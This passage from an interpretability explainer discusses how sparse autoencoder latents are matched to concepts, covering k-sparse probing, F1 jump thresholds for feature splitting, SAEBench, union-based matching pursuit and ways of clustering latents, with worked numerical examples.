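| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
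| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best group | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 |

The mean difference is slightly better for single neurons, and the L1 rule overtakes it at three, as one would expect if the L1 rule is better at finding neurons that complement each other. But the gaps are small, and the mean difference took about 0.3 seconds, against 8 for the L1 rule and 53 for the search. Averages over many concepts can hide a few bad groups, though. The setup also makes the rules more likely to agree, because Gurnee and colleagues first cut every layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference (50 for the search). This could have removed neurons that help only in combination with others before the other rules were applied.

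The selection rule hardly matters for the first latent in a group when the dictionary has an obvious candidate. Chanin and colleagues got nearly identical results on the letters from probing at $k=1$ and from taking the latent whose encoder direction best matches a linear probe. The rule matters more for the later latents, which determine whether a concept counts as split.

Even a perfect selection rule may return a group that is good enough for the probe but incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues note that a sparse probe can miss important neurons because they are redundant on the labelled data. In the example, leaving out A′ does not lower F1, but ablating the group to remove the concept from the model would leave A′ intact. Gurnee and colleagues' remedy is to remove the latents already found and search again.

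### Reading a jump in F1 as a split

Chanin and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 15, instead of fixing it in advance, and measured the F1 at each value. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ raises the F1 by more than 0.03, they count the added latent as part of a split. They reason that a latent can raise the F1 this much only if it captures part of the concept that the others miss.

In the SAE with the two L latents, the F1 for L rises by about 0.08 from $k=1$ to $k=2$, and every later step adds less than 0.01. For N, no step adds as much as 0.01, so N counts as unsplit. A clean, even split in two would raise the F1 for L by much more, from 0.67 to 1, so one of the L latents must already cover most of the concept.

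Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0, which fits the argument that sparsity favours specialised latents. They also found that the best single latent for a letter tends to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. A precise latent with low recall misses many positives that a second latent can detect.

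Chanin and colleagues say that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well and that they chose 0.03 because it is in the middle. That is plainly true for L and N, since no step falls in the range. It is less clear for pieces of intermediate size. Suppose the main latent for a letter catches 90% of the positives, a second latent catches another 5%, and neither fires wrongly. Adding the second latent raises the F1 by 0.027, from 0.947 to 0.974, which counts as a split at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.03.

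The same 5% can count in one dictionary and not in another. If the main latent catches only 40%, adding 5% raises the F1 from 0.571 to 0.621, which is easily enough to count. The main latent's recall falls at low L0, so some small pieces will start to count as splits there without having grown. This effect could explain part of the trend with L0.

The threshold also affects how much absorption is measured, because it separates splitting from absorption. Chanin and colleagues first use the jump rule to find the main latents for a letter, then look for tokens on which none of those latents activate and another latent represents the letter instead. A latent such as 1085, which represents "starts with S" only for the word "short", adds too little F1 to join the group, so its tokens can count as absorbed. With a lower threshold, more such latents would join and the measured absorption would drop.

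Very fine splits escape the rule altogether. If $m$ latents divide a concept equally and without errors, and the classifier answers "present" when any selected latent fires, the first step raises the F1 by

$$\frac{4}{m+2} - \frac{2}{m+1} = \frac{2m}{(m+1)(m+2)}$$

and each later step raises it by less. For $m = 64$ this is already below 0.03. A concept divided evenly over a hundred latents would therefore show no split at any $k$, and the F1 would still be only 0.26 with 15 latents. A flat curve means "one latent is enough" only if it is also high.

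*ESSI* uses a different stopping rule. It takes the smallest $k$, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on every latent in the dictionary. This rule can find a concept spread thinly over dozens of latents, but it can also stop before including every latent in a split. For example, if two latents together identify a concept perfectly, one catching 92% of the positives and the other 8%, the first alone has an accuracy of 0.96 on a balanced test. That is above the target of 0.95, so the group has one member. Under the jump rule the group has two, because adding the second latent raises the F1 from 0.958 to 1.

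There is a deeper problem with reading a jump as a split, which Gurnee and colleagues describe for neurons. When a probe with one neuron does badly and a probe with three does well, at least three things could be going on:

- The concept is a union. "Athlete" might consist of separate neurons for baseball players, footballers and so on.
- The concept is an intersection. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with a neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer.
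- The neurons are in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases but whose summed activation picks out "social security" almost perfectly.

Of the three cases, only the union is a split. Checking which neurons fire together helps identify it, because in a union of exclusive subtypes only one fires at a time, while superposition and intersection need several at once. SAEs are supposed to remove most superposition, but intersections remain possible. For example, if the concept list has "starts with uppercase L" and the dictionary has one latent for L and one for capital letters, the F1 will jump at $k=2$ although no latent has split.

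### SAEBench's version

Most people now encounter k-sparse probing as a benchmark score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One evaluation is sparse probing, with 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include recognising a person's profession from a biography, the topic of a news article, the sentiment or product category of a review, the language of a document and the programming language of a file. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens, and each latent's activations are averaged over the tokens. The benchmark reports accuracy. It selects latents by mean difference because Gurnee and colleagues had found that method about as good as slower ones.

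Karvonen and colleagues run $k$-sparse probing with $k$ of 1, 2 and 5. They base their analysis on $k=1$ because having a concept in a single latent is ideal for a human reader. They also follow Gao and colleagues, who had reported results for single latents. They accept that a model may distribute a concept over several latents, and that a larger $k$ is then better for studying the model's representations.

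Using $k=1$ for the headline score means taking the strict position on splitting. On a balanced test, a latent that never fires on negatives and fires on a share $r$ of the positives has an accuracy of $(1+r)/2$. If a wider dictionary splits a perfect latent into two equal halves, the accuracy of the best single latent drops from 1 to 0.75, even though the two latents together still cover every positive. Averaging over tokens reduces this drop when both halves fire in the same text, as with French nouns and verbs, but not when they fire in different texts. A low score at $k=1$ can therefore come from a bad dictionary or from a clean split.

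As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues applied the same procedure to the raw channels of the model's activations, without an SAE, and these scored about 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All their SAEs scored clearly higher. They also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B that still had its initial random weights, and these scored about the same as that copy's raw channels or lower. So the score responds to something that a model learns in training and that an SAE makes easier to read.

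It is much less useful for choosing between SAEs. Scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and values of L0. Gao and colleagues called their own version "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that a newer variant with 113 datasets still did poorly at separating versions of the same design.

SAEBench also uses the jump rule, in a separate evaluation of absorption. There $k$ goes up to 10, and a latent joins a letter's main group if it raises the F1 by more than 0.03.

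### What the fitted weights can hide

The logistic regression can score well even if the selected latents don't fire when the concept is present, because its weights can be negative and it sets its own cutoffs. Everything above treats a good score as a sign that they do fire.

In a set of 1,000 tokens, 100 start with L, 100 with M and 800 with something else. The dictionary has no latent for L, but it has a latent U that fires at strength 1 on every L and every M token, and a latent V that fires at strength 1 on every M token. A classifier for L with a weight of 10 on U, −10 on V and a bias of −5 gets every token right.

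| Token starts with | U | V | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 5 | Present |
| M | 1 | 1 | −5 | Absent |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | −5 | Absent |

U alone has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding V raises the F1 to 1. Under the jump rule, this counts as "starts with L" splitting over two latents, but V never fires on a token that starts with L. V gets credit because its firing indicates that the concept is absent.

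Whether V gets into the group depends on how the latents are selected. Its mean difference is −0.11, so the signed version of that rule would rank it near the bottom, while ranking by the absolute size of the weights could put it near the top. The signed rule wouldn't always keep out a latent with a negative weight, though. If V also fired on 20 of the L tokens, its mean difference would be positive (0.20 against 0.11), but the fit would still give it a negative weight because, among the tokens on which U fires, V would still be evidence for M.

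This credit is reasonable as evidence that the SAE kept the information about L. The information does survive in the dictionary, and a later layer of the model could subtract one direction from another just as the classifier does. But the credit doesn't show that the dictionary has latents for L, since someone browsing the dashboards would find only "L or M" and "M". Checking the signs of the classifier's weights is enough to catch the problem.

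Cutoffs are harder to notice because they matter even at $k=1$, where there is only one weight to inspect. With a single latent and a positive weight, the classifier predicts that the concept is present when the activation is above $-b/w$, and fitting can put this cutoff anywhere. Suppose a latent's activation is 3 on the 100 tokens that start with L and 0.5 on the other 900. If any positive activation counts as firing, the latent's precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. Fitting puts the cutoff between 0.5 and 3, which raises the F1 to 1.

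Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, which became more precise as the cutoff rose, is a milder case from a real model. This may not matter for a monitor, since its designers can choose a cutoff too. It matters for uses that treat every positive activation as meaningful, including circuit diagrams, which would show the invented latent as active on every token.

Chanin argues that sparse probing doesn't penalise latents for firing too often, and his experiments on artificial data support this. He compared the probing scores of 35 SAEs with two measures of quality, which he could calculate because the true features were known. At $k=1$, on concepts that matched a single true feature, the probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones, but only 0.31 with how accurately the latents fired. This may help explain a surprising result in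 SAEBench. Among the dictionaries with 65,000 latents, SAEs of the original ReLU design with an L0 above 200 scored best at $k=1$, although that L0 is well outside the range people normally use and the design did worse than the others on most of the benchmark's evaluations.

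## How can a union of latents be matched to a concept?

A k-sparse probe can score well with latents that fire in the wrong places, because its fitted weights and cutoffs correct for them. The union rule has nothing to fit. A concept counts as present on an input when at least one latent in the group $S$ fires there:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_j(x) > 0 \text{ for some } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

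Choosing the group still requires labels. After that, the latents' activations directly show whether the concept is present, as with the monitor that raises an alarm when any of its latents fires.

The rule removes the credit that a probe gave to the invented latents U ("L or M") and V ("M") in the last section. V fires only where U does, so adding V to U leaves the union unchanged, and the F1 for L stays at 0.67. The latent that fires weakly on every token still has an F1 of 0.18, because no fitted cutoff excludes its weak firings.

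### What each added latent does to the score

Adding a latent to a union can only add inputs on which the group fires, so recall never falls. Precision can fall, because every false firing of the new latent becomes a false firing of the group.

In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 carry the concept. Latents A, B, C and D fire on 400, 300, 150 and 100 of those tokens, and on 20, 30, 50 and 200 of the others. No two latents fire on the same token.

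| Group | Positives caught | False firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| A, B | 700 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | 850 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A, B, C, D | 950 | 300 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

With an F1 threshold of 0.7, the concept counts as absent from the dictionary at $k=1$ and covered at $k=2$. At $k=4$, the score is 0.84 if the rule requires exactly four latents, but it stays at 0.87 if the rule allows fewer, because the group can then leave out D.

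A short calculation gives the condition under which a latent helps. F1 equals $2T/(n+P)$, where $T$ is the number of positives caught, $n$ the number of inputs on which the group fires, and $P$ the number of positives. A latent that adds $a$ new positives and $b$ new false firings adds $2a$ to the top and $a+b$ to the bottom, so F1 rises exactly when

$$\frac{a}{a+b} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Only a third of D's firings are correct, which is less than half of 0.87, so adding D lowers the F1. If D had been added straight after A, when the F1 was 0.56, it would have raised the F1 to 0.58. A latent can therefore improve a group with a low F1 even if it would lower the F1 of a better group.

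### Crediting every precise latent

Setting a minimum precision for each member can keep such latents out. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, using SAEs for models trained on chess and Othello transcripts. They counted a latent as firing when its activation exceeded a set fraction of its maximum, and tried fractions from 0 upwards. For each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, they used 1,000 games to list every latent that predicted it with a precision of at least 0.95, with no limit on the size of the group. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the fact whenever any latent on its list fired, then compared the predicted board with the real one.

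The table gives their best average F1 scores. The single-latent columns use the best latent for each fact.

| | Chess, single latent | Chess, union | Othello, single latent | Othello, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two columns measure different things, so the gain from 0.48 to 0.85 can't be read as the amount of splitting in the chess dictionaries. *From States to Dynamics*, which uses a version of both measures, explains that the single-latent score averages over facts, so a rare fact counts as much as a common one, while the union score pools all the squares of all the boards. In that version, the single-latent score for Othello also cannot exceed 0.667, because the scoring skips empty squares but still divides by all 192 facts.

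The row for the untrained model is more informative. The union scores lower there than the best single latent, even though having no limit on group size might have let it do well by chance. Few latents in those dictionaries can have passed the precision test, and a fact with no precise latent gets no prediction.

A union of precise latents can still be imprecise. If ten latents all fire on the same 95 positives, and each also fires on 5 negatives that the others don't, each has a precision of 0.95. Their union fires on 95 positives and 50 negatives, so its precision is 0.66. To avoid this, a method has to consider the latents already in the group when it chooses another.

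### Building the group one latent at a time

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) choose latents this way in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. Matching pursuit is an older technique that approximates a signal by repeatedly picking the component that best fits what is left of the signal and subtracting it. Their version uses only yes-or-no values.

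1. For every latent and every example, write 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 if not.
2. Find the latent whose firings best match the positives that the group has not yet covered. At the start, these are all the positives.
3. Strike the positives that this latent covers off the list of uncovered ones, and add its firings to the group's.
4. Compute the group's F1 on the full set of labels. If it has not risen, discard the latent and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the group has $k$ members.

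On the four latents above, the procedure first picks A, which leaves 600 positives uncovered. It then adds B, which leaves 300, and C, which leaves 150. D is the best remaining match for those 150, but adding it would lower the group's F1 from 0.87 to 0.84, so the procedure stops with A, B and C.

Updating the list in step 3 keeps near-copies out of the group, whereas ranking latents by mean difference can let them in. Once latent A is in the group, a latent that covers only positives A already covers scores zero, because it matches none of the uncovered positives.

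Klotz and colleagues compared their stepwise procedure with taking the $k$ latents with the highest individual F1. For one SAE design at widths of 256 and 2,048, the plain ranking scored 0.08 and 0.16 at $k=10$ after a correction for chance (described below), while the stepwise procedure stayed at 0.34 and 0.40. Part of the gap arises because the stepwise procedure can stop early, but the plain ranking must take ten latents even when the fourth already lowers the score.

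The procedure can still miss good latents, because step 2 counts firings on already covered positives as errors, even though such firings don't lower the union's F1. Suppose the dictionary also has a latent G that fires on 250 positives and no negatives, and A already covers 200 of those positives. Adding G after A, B and C would raise the F1 from 0.87 to 0.90. But G matches the uncovered positives worse than D does, because 200 of its 250 firings count as errors. The procedure therefore tries D, which lowers the F1, and stops without trying G. Testing every remaining latent directly in the union would avoid this, but it would require recomputing the group's score for each one.

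### Why selection favours precision

Step 2 needs a measure of how well a latent matches the uncovered positives. The obvious choice is F1, but Klotz and colleagues recommend $F_{0.5}$, a member of the family

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

where $TP$ counts correct firings, $FN$ missed positives and $FP$ false firings. At $\beta = 1$ this is F1, and a miss costs as much as a false firing. At $\beta = 0.5$ a miss costs a quarter as much. The reason for the discount is that a later latent can make up for a miss, whereas nothing added to a union can undo a false firing.

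If the example also has a broad latent E, which fires on 800 of the 1,000 positives and on 600 negatives, selection by F1 starts with E, because its F1 is 0.67 and A's is 0.56. The group then includes 600 false firings, so its F1 could not exceed 0.77 even if later latents caught every remaining positive without error. Selection by $F_{0.5}$ starts with A, which scores 0.75 to E's 0.61, and can reach 0.87 by adding B and C.

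On the bird attributes described below, selecting latents by F1 gave a high score from the first latent, but the score soon stopped improving. Lower values of $\beta$ needed larger groups and tended to end with higher scores. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ is a compromise between a high final score and a small group. The stopping test in step 4 always uses F1, so the group as a whole must balance precision and recall even though its members are chosen mainly for precision.

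### Any latent or every latent

In Klotz and colleagues' paper, the printed formula for the final matching score joins a group's latents with a logical AND, so the group would fire only when all its members fire. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the procedure is designed to collect latents that fire on different examples, and the algorithm, the surrounding text and the later check with edited images all use OR. A and B never fire together, so their joint F1 would be 0 under AND instead of 0.80 under OR.

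The paper's own example of why groups are necessary does call for AND, though. In it, "striped belly" has split into a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly region. Their union fires on every striped bird, including one with stripes only on its back, and on every bird whose belly latent is active. Only birds on which both latents fire can have striped bellies. The concept is therefore an intersection, like "starts with uppercase L" in a dictionary with one latent for L and one for capitals. A k-sparse probe can credit latents for an intersection, but the union rule cannot.

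*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* builds all its groups by intersection, so, in contrast to a union, each added latent can remove false firings but can also lose positives. In one ReLU dictionary for image embeddings, five latents together identified photographs of tench, a fish, with an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for the best single latent. In the sparsest dictionaries, however, adding latents typically lowered the score because each latent covered a different portion of the concept, which is when a union helps.

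A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs on which every member of a group fires form a convex region, meaning one with no dents or holes. The inputs on which *no* member fires also form a convex region. An intersection therefore suits a concept whose examples sit together, surrounded by other inputs, while a union suits a concept whose examples lie in several directions around a central mass of negatives. The subtypes of a split concept can easily be arranged this way.

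### Results on birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues tested the union rule on image embeddings (one vector per image) from CLIP, a vision model that learns from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. The concepts came from the labels in two datasets. CUB has photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes for the colour, shape and pattern of body parts, and COCO has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained SAEs of four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) with 128 to 4,096 latents. These SAEs are narrow compared with those for language models, which often have 16,000 latents or more.

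Each dictionary's score is its average F1 over the attributes or objects, computed once with the best single latent for each and once with groups of up to three latents. There is no threshold for counting an attribute or object as present, so the result is again an average score.

The raw average rewards wide dictionaries too much. The score of an untrained SAE with random weights grew steadily from width 128 to width 4,096 on both collections and with both vision models, because more latents mean more chances that one of them happens to match the labels. Even a useless latent that fires on every image gets an F1 of 0.46 on a concept present in 30% of them. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same width, matched to the concepts in the same way. This removes much of the effect of chance. It also helps with another weakness, which is that, as they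 define the score, the same images are used to select a group and to grade it.

After the correction, groups of up to three latents scored higher than single latents for all four designs on both collections, and selection by $F_{0.5}$ tended to do best. The advantage was larger with DINOv2 on the birds, where single latents scored poorly at every width. For JumpReLU on the bird attributes with CLIP, the group score rose up to width 4,096, apart from a dip at 256, while the single-latent score slowly fell. We would expect this if wider dictionaries were splitting attributes that narrower ones kept whole. Someone looking only at single latents would have concluded that the dictionary was getting worse.

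Greater width didn't always help, even with groups. On the birds with CLIP, BatchTopK dictionaries scored best at a width of 512, Matryoshka at 256 and TopK at 2,048. Sparsity also mattered. In TopK dictionaries of width 1,024, scores held up with 16 or 32 active latents per image but dropped with 64 or 128.

Every design scored well below a linear probe on the raw embeddings. So for most attributes, the embeddings contained the information in an easily readable form, but groups of three latents recovered only part of it. Some of the rest may be spread over more than three latents, and some may be in combinations that a union cannot express, such as "stripes and belly". Rarity may also contribute. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the group matched to that attribute showed them.

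Klotz and colleagues usually limited a union to three latents because average scores levelled off beyond that. With a limit of 20 on one TopK dictionary, half of the 312 bird attributes used five latents or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They suggest that the dictionary has not properly learned an attribute that takes so many.

The sizes of these groups are hard to interpret, because the stopping rule accepts any rise in F1, however small. In the worked example, a latent that added three new positives and two new false firings to A, B and C would join the group, even though it would raise F1 by less than 0.001. Under the jump rule of Chanin and colleagues, it would need to raise F1 by 0.03. So an attribute with a group of eight may be split eight ways, or it may have two latents that contribute substantially and six that fit quirks of the labels.

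Klotz and colleagues deliberately record only whether a latent fires, not how strongly, so that a latent that means one thing when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly gets a lower score. They compared their procedure with a similar one that uses the strengths. On COCO the two scored about the same at small and moderate widths. On the birds, the version with strengths scored barely better than an untrained SAE. This supports the binary rule for finding latents that match yes-or-no labels, but it is little evidence about concepts such as years, whose value may be readable only from the strengths.

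To test whether the matched latents respond to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted, or a street scene with the car removed. After checks by a classifier and by hand, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then measured how reliably a group switched on when its attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. Groups from an untrained SAE hardly responded. For trained dictionaries, a better match did not always mean a better response. With TopK on the birds and CLIP, the match kept improving up to a width of 2,048, while the response peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the response fell at large widths for three of the four designs, although the match had held steady or improved. With DINOv2 the decline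 was milder. A latent matched to "sports ball" suggests how this can happen. The four images that activated it most strongly were all about tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. If balls and tennis usually appear together in a collection, matching by labels can't separate a latent for one from a latent for the other, and a wider dictionary contains more latents that can be mismatched in this way.

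### Latents that serve several concepts

Klotz and colleagues match each concept separately, so one latent can join any number of groups, which they regard as a strength. For example, "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share a latent for yellow, with other latents for what is specific to each. But adding latents to a union can only add firings. If the yellow latent fires on a bird with a yellow throat and a grey head, that is an error for "yellow head", and no other latent in the group can cancel it.

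Under the union rule, sharing a latent therefore works only when the concepts nearly always occur together. Suppose the yellow latent fires on 250 birds, including all 200 with a yellow head, all 200 with a yellow crown and all 200 with a yellow throat. Its F1 is 0.89 for each attribute. With a threshold of 0.7, all three would count as covered, although the dictionary does not distinguish them. Something similar happened with "orange upperparts" in CUB, where three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched group showed birds that were orange underneath.

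Nested concepts often share latents in language models too. *A Geometric View* examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the first letters of words. For each prefix, it found the latents that fired on at least 70% of the prefix's tokens and chose the one that fired least often overall. It chose the same latent for both prefixes in 39% of about 58,000 pairs where the second prefix is longer and starts with the first, such as "w" and "wa". The latent chosen for "b" also fired on tokens like "getBean" and "listBox".

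The board-game method of Karvonen and colleagues relies on sharing latents between concepts. A latent that fires on one common arrangement of pieces is precise for every piece in it, so the method lists that latent for each piece. This is reasonable for rebuilding the board, but it can credit the dictionary with a dozen facts because of one latent that represents none of them separately.

An exclusive rule would let each latent count towards only one concept. *SynthSAEBench* uses such a rule for its artificial data, where the true features are known. It pairs latents with features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing whose directions agree best overall. It also matches each latent independently to its closest feature and reports the fraction of latents that have a match of their own. A dictionary in which ten latents all point closest to the same feature scores low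 on this measure.

For the yellow latent, exclusive assignment would cut the credit from three attributes to one, which seems right. It does worse on lists that contain both a concept and its subtypes. If a list has "starts with L" and "starts with uppercase L", the uppercase latent is needed for both. With the invented counts for lowercase and uppercase L used earlier, sharing that latent gives both concepts an F1 of 0.95. Under exclusive assignment, either "starts with L" gets both latents and the other concept gets none, or the uppercase latent goes to "starts with uppercase L" and the F1 for "starts with L" drops to 0.71. In both cases, one of the two concepts misses an F1 threshold of 0.8, although the dictionary represents both well.

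Exclusive assignment also limits how many concepts a narrow dictionary can cover. The bird collection has 312 attributes, so a dictionary of 128 latents could cover at most 41% of them, and fewer if any group had more than one member. Much of the score that Klotz and colleagues' narrowest dictionaries achieved on the birds must therefore come from sharing latents between attributes. The Hungarian algorithm is also difficult to apply to unions because it needs a fixed value for each pairing of a latent and a concept, but a latent's value in a union depends on which other latents are in the group.

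A milder rule would let concepts share latents but not have identical groups. *A Geometric View* makes this assumption when it calculates how many concepts a dictionary of a given width can represent. The rule handles both examples sensibly. The three yellow attributes would count once, while "starts with L" (two latents) and "starts with uppercase L" (one of the two) would both keep their credit. But each latent in a group would need to provide a minimum gain. Otherwise, "yellow head" and "yellow crown" could each include one nearly irrelevant latent and be credited separately because their groups differ.

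## Can latents be grouped before any concept is consulted?

In all the methods so far, labels determine which latents are grouped together. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 730 billion groups of three, so a search guided by labels can find a trio that nobody would have considered a unit beforehand. Suppose instead that someone sorts the latents into 4,000 clusters before looking at any concepts, treats each cluster as a union, picks the one with the best F1 for a concept, and checks it on held-out examples. The labels are then used only to choose among existing clusters, so a good match is again evidence about the dictionary, much as it is for a single latent.

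Clusters could also fill gaps in the labelled data. A cluster that contains both L latents would detect the capitals even if every labelled example were lowercase. Both benefits require a criterion that groups the latents of a split concept without using the concept.

### Similar decoder directions

The criterion that takes the least computation compares decoder directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues) compares two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. It links a latent in one to a latent in the other if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7, and treats every set of latents joined by a chain of links as a family. This suits feature splitting, because two latents that resemble the same parent in the smaller dictionary end up in one family even if they don't resemble each other much.

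They chose the cut-off without concept labels, by adding latents from the wider dictionary to the narrower one, one at a time, and measuring the reconstruction error. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already in the narrower dictionary tended to lower the error, so they carried new information. More similar latents tended to raise it, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. The cut-off for the Gemma Scope dictionaries was 0.4, so 0.7 doesn't apply to every collection of dictionaries.

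An illustration from the same paper shows how much the grouping can depend on the cut-off. A model represents three colours and three shapes. The narrow dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and the wide one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the six directions are at right angles and colour and shape contribute equally to each combination, "blue square" has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ to both "blue" and "square". A cut-off of 0.7 links all fifteen latents into one family, and a cut-off of 0.75 gives no links. No cut-off gives a family for "blue", because "blue square" is equally close to "square". In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found latents in the wider dictionary that closely resembled several latents in the narrower one.

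Cosine similarity also fails for concepts that vary continuously. If latents tile a circle, those on opposite sides point in opposite directions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which sorts directions into groups that each span a low-dimensional space, so latents from all around a circle could share a group. Someone still has to choose the number of groups, and the paper uses 512 and then 768.

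### Latents that fire together

Another option is to group latents that tend to fire on the same inputs, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls a feature family. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measures joint firing with the phi coefficient,

$$\varphi = \frac{n N_{11} - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i (n - N_i)\, N_j (n - N_j)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers on which each latent fires, and $N_{11}$ is the number on which both do. It is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always fire together.

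In an invented sample of 1,000 tokens, the lowercase L latent fires on 60 and the uppercase one on 40, never on the same token. Their phi is −0.05, below the 0 expected for unrelated latents. A third latent fires only on "like", which accounts for 30 of the 60 lowercase tokens, and its phi with the lowercase latent is 0.70. Clustering by joint firing would therefore group the lowercase latent with the "like" latent, which adds nothing to recall, and leave out the uppercase latent, which would add 40 tokens. More data wouldn't help, because no token starts with both letters.

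Joint firing misses every clean split, because the pieces by definition never fire on the same token. It does find other kinds of group, such as latents whose intersection is the concept, or latents that cover overlapping parts of a continuous concept. Counting over whole texts instead of tokens recovers some splits, such as the one between French nouns and French verbs.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion, even in dictionaries that reconstruct activations perfectly. In real latents, similarity of direction and similarity of firing often agree. Among pairs from the two GPT-2 dictionaries with a decoder similarity above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that one explained 87% of the variation in the other.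 But one dictionary was only twice as wide as the other, so most latents can't have split many ways.

Suvorikova and colleagues also consider comparing latents by how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the output depends linearly on the activation, this causal similarity equals the joint-firing similarity multiplied by a cosine, so it is also zero for latents that never fire together. Zhang and Wang avoided this problem with their two determiner latents by adding both directions at the same positions, whether or not the latents fired there.

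A narrower dictionary helps here as well. Suvorikova and colleagues model a split as one latent with activation $z$ in the narrow dictionary and several in the wide one, each equal to $z$ on its own region of inputs and zero elsewhere. They measure joint firing by

$$\rho = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations of the two latents and $E$ is the average over inputs. Between a piece and its parent, $\rho$ is the square root of the piece's share of the parent's energy (its mean squared activation). For equal pieces this gives:

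| Number of pieces | Similarity of a piece to the parent | Similarity of two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.3 would group up to eleven equal pieces through their parent but miss every piece of an equal hundred-way split. The jump rule for k-sparse probes also misses splits into many pieces.

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the cut-off with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Each latent starts with its share of its dictionary's total energy, and similar latents count as close together. In their model of a split, all the parent's energy goes to the pieces, however many there are. The share of a latent's energy that goes to a given group therefore measures how far the group has replaced it. This result is for a problem that contains only the parent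 and its pieces, whereas in a full dictionary all the latents compete for the energy. The method also needs the groups to be specified in advance, so it can check a proposed cluster but doesn't form one.

### Similar explanations and similar contexts

People can tell that latents 7112 and 7657 belong together because their descriptions are similar. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) automates this comparison for an SAE with 36,864 latents, trained on the language model SmolLM2. A second language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from the 16 contexts that activated it most, and a third model turned each explanation into a vector. Latents with similar explanations then form clusters.

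Grouping latents by their explanations can unite pieces that never fire together and have different directions, provided the explanations are accurate. It would miss absorption, because an explanation of latent 1085 as "short" would be very different from the explanation of the S latent. Explanations can also be too vague. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares decoder directions with explanations for 2,000 latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Latents with very different directions sometimes had similar explanations, because the explanations on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, tended to be broad.

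Clustering by explanation also relies on concepts. It uses no labelled examples, but the model that writes the explanations learned its vocabulary from people, so a match between a concept list and a cluster is partly a match between two human descriptions. The method can't group fragments with no evident theme, such as those Makelov and colleagues found for the position of a name, because they have no shared explanation.

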